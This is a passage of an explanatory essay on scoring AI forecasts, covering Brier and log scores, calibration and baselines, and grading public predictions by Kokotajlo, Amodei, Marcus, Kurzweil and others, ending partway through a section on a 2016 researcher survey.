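# Learning from forecast errors in AI: checking who was right and weighting their views

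## Forecasts, scores and the measures of AI progress they refer to

Forecasting AI progress means stating what AI systems will be able to do, or what effects they will have, and by when. Researchers, company leaders, sceptics and professional forecasters all do it, some with dates and probabilities and others only in vague remarks. Enough of those dates have passed that anyone can check who was right. Statisticians and meteorologists developed the main methods for checking around 1950, because weather forecasters also give probabilities.

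Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. One question asked for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three companies that build large AI models. The survey form listed the current figure as $4.7 billion, and the median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI's review of the survey. Another question asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. The median forecaster gave that a 60% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

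The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The 60% forecast is harder to judge because it allowed for either outcome.

### The parts of a forecast

A gradable forecast has a question, a date, a number and a resolution rule. The number is a probability if the answer is yes or no, and usually a median and a range if the answer is a quantity. The resolution rule sets beforehand how the outcome will be decided. Even so, a question can become impossible to grade. One question in AI Digest's survey asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so nobody's forecast on it counted.

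A careful resolution rule includes provisions for changes in the measure. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The index combines many AI tests into one scale, and the question resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of December 31, 2026. If Epoch changes its method, its latest official scores count. If the scores change their meaning, the person in charge of the question may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Some discretion of this kind is probably unavoidable.

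In one snapshot, the bettors on that question put a 21% probability on a score of 165 to 170, 29% on 170 to 175, 19% on 175 to 180, and smaller amounts on ranges further out. The mode, or most likely value, lies in the range with the highest probability, 170 to 175. The median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, is about 172. The 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, runs from roughly 162 to 183.

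For this question the mode and the median nearly coincide. They often differ for timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, because a milestone can arrive very late but cannot arrive in the past. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and every later year a little less. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030, the year the running total passes 50%. Forecasts on Metaculus, a large forecasting site, are lopsided in the same way. In July 2026 its users' median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, with a range that began 11 months earlier and ended 26 months later.

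Newspapers have misreported AI forecasts by confusing the most likely year with the median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which was roughly the authors' most likely year. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists newspapers that misreported how the forecasts later changed. The Washington Post, for example, compared the old most likely year with the new median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved from 2028 to December 2030. That is a sizeable delay, but counting from 2027 overstates it by a year.

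Forecasters' 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. By Epoch AI's count, only 57.7% of the 111 valid intervals on the revenue question did, so these forecasters were overconfident about revenue. But they were all forecasting the same outcome, so this is closer to one test than to 111 independent tests.

### Two scores for a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

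The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the Brier score to Brier in 1950 and the log score to Good in 1952.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
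|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

The two scores differ sharply in how they penalise extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the Brier score, a failed 99% forecast gets a penalty of 0.98, and the maximum is 1, so going up to 99.9% adds almost no risk. Under the log score, the same step lowers the score by a further 2.3 points if the event fails to happen and raises it by 0.009 if it happens. Metaculus uses this comparison in its *Scores FAQ* to warn users against extreme forecasts. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus prevents this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

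MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who receives the harsher treatment to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. This treatment can be awkward for a record of a dozen AI forecasts, though, because one reckless answer decides the whole ranking.

When a question has more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score can rank a forecaster higher for a forecast that put less probability on what happened. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0%. The first gets the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. The log score depends only on the probability given to the win, so the second forecaster does better. The two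 scores can disagree in this way on questions split into ranges, like the one on Manifold, but not on yes-or-no questions.

### Why honesty pays

Both scores are proper, the statisticians' term for a score that gives forecasters the best expected result when they state the probability they believe. Many sensible-looking scores are not. For example, a forecaster's score could be the probability he or she gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the true chance is about 17%. Metaculus calculates that an honest forecast of 17% would then earn 0.72 on average, while a dishonest forecast of 5% would earn 0.80.

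For the Brier score the proof takes a line or two, and *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, gives a version of it. Let *q* be the true probability and *p* the stated one. The event happens with probability *q* and costs (1 − *p*)², or fails with probability 1 − *q* and costs *p*². The average cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term measures the unpredictability of the event, and it remains even for a perfect forecaster. For the log score, the average score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its derivative to zero again gives *p* = *q*.

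*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21, while forecasts of 90% and 50% both average 0.25. Under the log score, where higher is better, the 70% forecast averages −0.61, the 50% forecast −0.69 and the 90% forecast −0.76, so the overconfident forecast scores worse than the uninformative one. For this reason, the two scores sometimes rank forecasters differently, usually because of a few confident forecasts that were wrong.

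The guarantee covers the score but not prizes for coming first. MacKay points out that a contestant in second place near the end of a tournament does better to exaggerate their forecasts and hope to get lucky.

### Calibration and telling events apart

A forecaster is calibrated if things he or she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be useless.

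Suppose three people forecast the same 100 questions, of which 50 turn out yes. Anna gives each question a 50% chance of yes. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben splits the questions into two groups of 50, giving 80% to each question in the first group and 20% to each in the second. In the first group 40 turn out yes, and in the second 10 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he scores a better 0.16 because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Carla splits the questions exactly as Ben does but gives 95% and 5%. She is badly overconfident, but her score of 0.18 is still much better than Anna's.

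MacKay gives the general formula. With the sign turned so that lower is better, the average Brier score is

uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of all events that happened, and no forecaster can change it. Discrimination measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's piles differ from *f*. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said about a pile and how often its events happened. For Carla the sum is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225. (MacKay and most statisticians call the middle term "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

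The split is useful because the two faults need different fixes. Carla or someone else could correct her forecasts by moving every number towards 50%, but Anna needs to learn about the subject.

Estimating both quantities takes many questions, and AI forecasts rarely cover enough. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) plots a calibration curve for machine-learning researchers' predictions on 32 tasks, but the point for "90% likely" is based on only one task.

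### A score needs something to beat

AI Digest's forecasters answered three yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk ratings that have since resolved. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The Brier scores are therefore 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, with an average just under 0.26. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, so the median forecasts did very slightly worse than that. The average is hard to interpret without this baseline, and three questions are far too few to conclude much from.

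Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is often too easy to beat. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning scores 0.09 without knowing anything about that day's weather. Levermore's researchers scored 0.19, but most of their apparent lead over 0.25 came from the fact that most of the tasks had not become feasible. By Levermore's judgement, 10 of the 32 had, and someone who had said 31% for every task would have scored about 0.21. That baseline is a little unfair to the researchers because it uses hindsight. Levermore also moved all their dates 1.5 times further away or closer, and the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27, which is better evidence that they knew something about the pace of progress.

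Forecasts of quantities are usually compared with a baseline of "no change" or "the trend continues". For revenue, the no-change baseline was $4.7 billion, which was too low by a factor of more than six. The $16 billion forecast also missed, but it earns some credit for being closer. The baseline has to be chosen before the outcome is known, or people can dispute that choice as well.

Scores are also hard to compare when forecasters answer different questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's model o3, against 0.149 for a human crowd in an earlier study. The crowd had answered different questions, and Lu warns that such scores are not directly comparable. MacKay concludes that no adjustment makes comparisons between scores from different tournaments fully fair.

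Metaculus uses two scores based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with a forecast that gives every outcome equal probability. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. This adjusts for the question's difficulty, but it makes the score depend on who else answered, so someone who is average among experts can score lower than someone who is good among beginners.

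### What AI forecasts are about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and testers score AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real software problems, and the score is the percentage solved. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1. A system that beats the expert's result scores above 1.

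Benchmarks give forecasters clear numbers, but these can mislead. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Scores can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI measured 18.7%.

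The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is meant to avoid the ceiling on scores by using task length as its scale. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it is 80%.

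METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The AI usually finishes several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can also do better on some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

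The measure also changes over time. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. There may therefore be no reliable way to resolve a forecast of a 100-hour horizon when it comes due.

Annualized revenue is the current rate of revenue expressed as a yearly amount, so in a fast-growing business it is much higher than the money received over the past year. Epoch AI puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate to $30.4 billion a year later, the two companies would have received only about $15 billion in 2025. Anyone who misread the survey question as asking for the year's total would have thought the $16 billion forecast nearly perfect.

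Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive attract the most attention and are the hardest to grade. The dates depend heavily on how human-level AI is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Some groups pick narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. This is easier to picture than human-level AI, though an outsider would still have to guess which the company would prefer. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added that its dates assume progress is as fast as technically feasible. A missed date will therefore not count as an error if governments slow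 development, so anyone scoring the forecast will have to judge whether they did.

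## Turning a public statement about AI into a prediction that can be graded

Most influential views on AI were stated without probabilities, in interviews with company leaders, sceptics' newsletters and researchers' essays. Someone has to turn them into questions with dates and outcomes before they can be given a Brier score. The grader collects everything the person said on the subject, establishes the date and wording of each statement, and decides what would count as coming true. The grader then assigns a probability to words such as "likely" and gives the list to people with no stake in the answer.

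Each of these steps can bias the result, sometimes by a large amount. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several well-known futurists, checked the Wikipedia list behind one article that repeated the claim and put the figure at 7%.

### Collecting every statement

People mostly remember the forecasts that were very right or very wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks public predictions chosen for being the "loudest". Five of its eleven predictions had settled by September 2026, and only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so this one-in-five success rate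 is weak evidence of how well these people forecast in general. Choosing people who are famous for having been right creates the opposite bias.

Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned the study and writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked these three because they were famous for their stories. Arb ignored the stories and searched 475 files of their nonfiction, about a third of the total, for every prediction it could find. A grader needs all of a writer's predictions because they can contradict each other. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

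Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The last column covers only predictions rated 4 or 5, and both percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, all | Share right, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
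| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Scores depend a good deal on how ambiguous predictions are graded. Asimov's 44% would have been 35% if Arb had counted all his ambiguous predictions as wrong, and 56% if it had counted them as right. Karnofsky, who argues that people should take long-range AI forecasts seriously, calls the overall record "fine" but admits that no clear benchmark separates fine from bad.

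### Deciding what would count

Most of the three writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This is reasonable, but it means that the grader decided part of the forecast.

Wording causes more trouble when a statement contains more than one claim. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so the prediction is graded a miss. That seems right for Hinton's career advice. But he also predicted how well software would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. A careful grader would grade the advice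 and the prediction about software separately.

The grader should write the rule before looking at the outcome, because hindsight can lead people to dismiss correct predictions or credit wrong ones. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised it had come true under a different name. Admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller make the reverse mistake when they credit him with predicting Bitcoin. Fuller did foresee an accounting system for wealth based on energy, but Luu points out that Bitcoin does not come close to the rest of his description.

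### Putting a number on "likely"

Karnofsky mentions an assessment that judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's famous book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. One reader, Luke Muehlhauser, took Kahn and Wiener to be 90–95% sure of each forecast and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. If they were 90% sure, their average Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If they were only 60% sure, the score is 0.27. The score for the same forecasts therefore depends on how much confidence a reader decades later assumes they expressed.

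If a statement is ambiguous, it is best to ask the forecaster what they meant. If that isn't possible, a grader can publish the score under two or three readings and check whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

Vague nouns and adjectives have the same effect as vague probabilities. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, first gave this a 35% chance. After seeing that traders on Manifold put it at 60%, the writer raised his estimate to 50%, partly because he was willing to be generous about what would count.

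### Finding graders without a stake

Kurzweil's 86% is an extreme case of self-grading, but outside graders also disagree. Karnofsky reports that assessors found about as many true as false predictions among those Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, but almost three times as many false as true among those he made about 2019. Luu's grade of 7% was for a different list of predictions, though Luu also seems to be a strict grader. *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that he is an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The assessors could not decide slightly more than a tenth of his predictions.

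A single independent grader is therefore not enough. Publishing a reason for every verdict helps because others can then dispute it. Arb offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change. AI Forecast Ledger also has two AI models check its verdicts blind.

### The hard case: "What 2026 looks like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities and wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from the story. Grading each sentence as a confident forecast is therefore too harsh, though not every loose resemblance to real events should count as a correct prediction.

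Much of the technology developed as he predicted. He expected chatbots in 2022 to be fun but erratic, and training runs in 2023 to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with enough revenue to recoup the cost within a year or so. He thought that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", where several AI calls write notes, divide up work and check one another, which is close to what people now call agents. He expected AI assistants to finally become useful for serious work in 2026.

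Kokotajlo's predictions about society were much less accurate. He predicted that AI propaganda would surge from 2024, and that by 2026 the internet would be split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. In his story, one religious group had its own email client and payment system. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they did not.

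Some claims correctly predicted a result but not how it would come about. Kokotajlo thought developers would get agents by training language models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. Whether "agents by 2025" counts as correct depends on whether the grader is judging the event or the explanation. The explanation matters to someone deciding how far to trust Kokotajlo's next one.

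Three reviews of the scenario reach different verdicts. The warmest is from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right." Alexander then listed three exceptions: the missing propaganda and two events that came earlier than in the scenario, the US chip export controls and an AI good at Diplomacy. He had a stake, because he was introducing the successor scenario, which he had helped to write. He was also judging whether the scenario as a whole read like a roughly correct history, which is a much looser test than checking it claim by claim.

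Jonny Spicer checked Kokotajlo's predictions in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He pulled out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (The post's totals for the last two are 8 and 6, but its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7.) Claims about later years were less accurate, with 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer found technical claims generally more accurate than those about society, and thought Kokotajlo had somewhat underestimated how capable AI would be.

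This is the best evidence of the three, but it has some weaknesses. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, who did not endorse all of them. One of the claims Spicer found most impressive was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. He first cited as evidence a model that had used less than a tenth of that, then switched to one that had used 3×10²⁵ when a reader objected. Finding a model near the predicted number does not show that the claim was right, because the claim was about the largest run.

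Spicer also multiplied correctness (0 to 2) by Arb's difficulty rating (1 to 5), which gave Kokotajlo an average of 3.37 against Asimov's 2.50. The comparison is unfair because, as Spicer notes, Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. The formula also doesn't penalize wild guesses that turn out wrong. A claim of difficulty 5 with a one-in-four chance of being right earns 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points for a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right.

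Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), and was harder on himself than Alexander had been. He called the Diplomacy route "totally wrong", agreed that he had overestimated how fast chip factories could be built, and said that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He said that he had basically missed on propaganda, but also that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. A resolution rule written in 2021, such as one based on the share of political posts that come from bots, would have prevented that second answer, or at least shown whether anyone had the data.

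When asked how far readers should now move towards his views, Kokotajlo said "not zero, but not infinite either", which seems about right. The scenario is strong evidence that in 2021 he understood where language models were heading. It is weaker evidence than 19 hits out of 35 might suggest, because he built each year on the one before, and many of the hits follow from one good idea, that models which predict text would become chatbots and then agents. He had challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that did better. Such scenarios are a fair baseline in principle, but hardly anybody wrote one.

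### Company leaders and a sceptic under one rule

A fair rule for everybody is to use the plain meaning of the words when the statement was made, hold the forecaster to the date they gave, and compare the forecast with a simple baseline. People tend to relax parts of this rule for whichever side they favour.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that within a year it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He gave a clear number and date, but didn't say whose code he meant or whether single-use scripts count. AI Forecast Ledger grades the 90% claim as missed. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research also thought the claim had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. In autumn 2025 he guessed that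 AI wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed and a larger share of their single-use scripts.

If "code" has its plain meaning of code in general, this prediction was wrong. A grader could get closer to 90% by counting only Anthropic's code and including the scripts, but it would be unfair to choose that definition after the fact. Reaching 90% a year or two later wouldn't make the claim right either, because it was about speed. Nobody can grade the other half of the statement until its "may" is replaced with a probability.

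Greenblatt adds that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure anyway. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster when it was already writing much of their code, so we would have learned little about its effect on their work even if the prediction had been exactly right.

Anthropic made a larger claim that same month, in advice to the US government. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei's fuller description has them working alone on tasks for weeks, in millions of copies. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities:

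- doing all or virtually all AI research and development without human help
- doing virtually all the remote research work of any one company in most relevant fields
- doing the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the prediction false if AI systems can obviously do none of these three things by the start of July 2027. This test is generous to Anthropic, since a system that could do one of them would leave the result undecided. The result also depends on what outsiders can see, because a company may not release its strongest models.

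Greenblatt read Anthropic's "we expect" as a probability of about 50%, and gave the event 6% himself. If the event doesn't happen, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 and Greenblatt's will be 0.004. If it does happen, Anthropic's score will still be 0.25, but Greenblatt's will be 0.88. A non-occurrence should shift opinion only modestly, because it is less than twice as likely on Greenblatt's forecast (94%) as on Anthropic's (50%). An occurrence would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's forecast as on Greenblatt's.

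Since July 2027 was a long way off, Greenblatt also worked out what Anthropic should expect sooner, by shortening the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take employees two weeks by June 2026, and would do virtually all research engineering by December 2026. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt's checkpoints are useful, but they are his guesses, so Anthropic can't be graded on them. METR's trend may also have been too slow. Its warning about measurements above 16 hours dates from May 2026, so models were probably near that figure months early.

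Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, publishes predictions every year and grades them, which few people on either side of the debate do. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. A critic on LessWrong graded the same predictions at Marcus's request and gave him 3.25 out of seven.

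The gap comes mostly from wording. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. The critic counted more than 20. Marcus protested that there had been very few when he wrote and that people were surprised to hear such models would become widespread. He was right about the direction, but the count exceeded his upper limit of ten.

Marcus had also predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did release its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The critic considered those a massive advance. Marcus had graded his prediction on the part about GPT-5, while the critic graded it on "no massive advance". A plain "no GPT-5 this year" would have been an impressive call, because in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of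 GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%.

For 2025, Marcus sorted 25 predictions into high, medium and low confidence, which is an improvement. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Nine of those 17 say that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or light regulation in the US. Three of the nine say that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors will persist in generative AI, and these are close to being the same prediction. A "no change" baseline would have scored nearly as well on much of the list.

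Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025. That result counts against Musk, who had guessed that it would, but not against Kokotajlo, who did not expect AGI that year either. Marcus deserves more credit for predicting that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, because that claim included a number and could have turned out to be wrong.

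Marcus has also admitted mistakes. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI at rising valuations, and that AI misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. Kokotajlo, who is on the opposite side of the AI debate, made much the same mistake about propaganda.

### Why hit rates mislead

The State of AI Report has one of the longest public scorecards in the field. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

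Neither figure means much unless you know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record in Luu's review, mostly because he makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of bad bets. The State of AI Report makes the same point about its own forecasts, noting that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

One remedy is to estimate how difficult the predictions are before the outcomes are known. The LessWrong commentary did this for the ten predictions that the State of AI Report made in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro estimated that about 3.1 of them would come true. The result was 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The report did a little worse than the estimate if only full hits count, but better if partial hits get half credit, which brings its score to 4.5. Whether it beat the estimate therefore depends on how much credit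 partial hits get, and the report's authors decide for themselves which predictions were partial hits.

They do not seem to abuse this. They claimed 5 out of 10 for the previous year's list, and an observer quoted in the commentary thought they could have claimed 7 or 8. Some hits are still debatable. For example, they had predicted that a major conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist, and they counted a paper that passed a workshop's review but was then withdrawn by its makers, as agreed beforehand.

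Many of their failed predictions were right about the event but expected it too soon. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Collier credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing the fight over chips, but Kokotajlo expected it in 2024 and the controls came in 2022, so he would lose that credit under equally strict grading. A rule that allowed for errors in timing would have to count both predictions as correct.

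### Whether Eliezer Yudkowsky has a record at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades and has said that he anticipated developments better than his opponents. One critic, who advocates replacing opinions with scored forecasts, objected that Yudkowsky has no forecasting track record. The critic argued that a track record requires a long series of forecasts with probabilities, as on Metaculus, and that Yudkowsky avoids making statements that anyone could score.

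A defender of Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone in the field meets this standard, and that Amodei and the other researchers people compare with Yudkowsky don't either. The defender also pointed out that if Yudkowsky has no record by this standard, the critic can't also say he has a bad one. Yet the critic was passing on other people's lists of Yudkowsky's bad predictions, and those lists fell short of the same standard.

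The critic reasonably replied that when somebody claims to anticipate things well, it is fair to point to statements that look wrong, even if nobody can score them. That works as a rebuttal of the boast, but neither those statements nor a list of things Yudkowsky got right can produce an accuracy figure.

Yudkowsky has made some gradable predictions. AI Forecast Ledger credits him with a "hit" for AI winning a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, on which he had a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. But the bet shows only that he thought the event more likely than Christiano did, while "hit" suggests he said it would happen. He has a very short record of gradable predictions and a large body of opinion outside it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much that record is worth. The defender guessed that even a hundred scored benchmark forecasts would supply only 1–10% of the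 evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI.

### When a careful question still goes wrong

Professional forecasters can also misinterpret their own numbers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP, a survey that puts questions about AI to a panel of experts and other forecasters. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

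The share of a panel expected to choose an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate 90% likely to win. Similarly, an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. Another expert may think rapid progress is 50% likely, expect almost the whole panel to agree if it happens, and not know whether to answer 50% or 100%. One of the survey's authors defended settling the question by a later vote of the panel, saying that this lets the institute reward accurate answers on a subject with no objective measure.

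The summary also dropped the words "best match", which matter because the slow scenario was the lowest option. In that scenario, AI already handles about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less still had to choose it. In December 2025, after critics had pressed the point about votes and probabilities, the institute corrected its report. It now describes the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

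## Which groups predicted AI progress best

Surveys and tournaments allow the fairest comparison between groups of forecasters, because everyone answers the same questions at about the same time and the organisers write the rules beforehand. Several have covered AI since 2016. In most of them, AI experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments), and both groups underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests. But forecasters weren't too cautious about everything, and on some recent questions superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts do.

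### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. She got 352 replies and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Levermore gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.19, which suggests that the researchers had a fair sense of the overall pace. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. When he reassigned the forecasts to the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers also seem to have known something about which tasks were easier.

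The scoring was rough. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, Levermore scored them as giving it 10% over the five and a half years in question, though they must have meant a figure between the two. The answers also depended on the wording. Grace asked some questions about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When she asked for the year in which this had a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away, but when she asked for its chance of existing in 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

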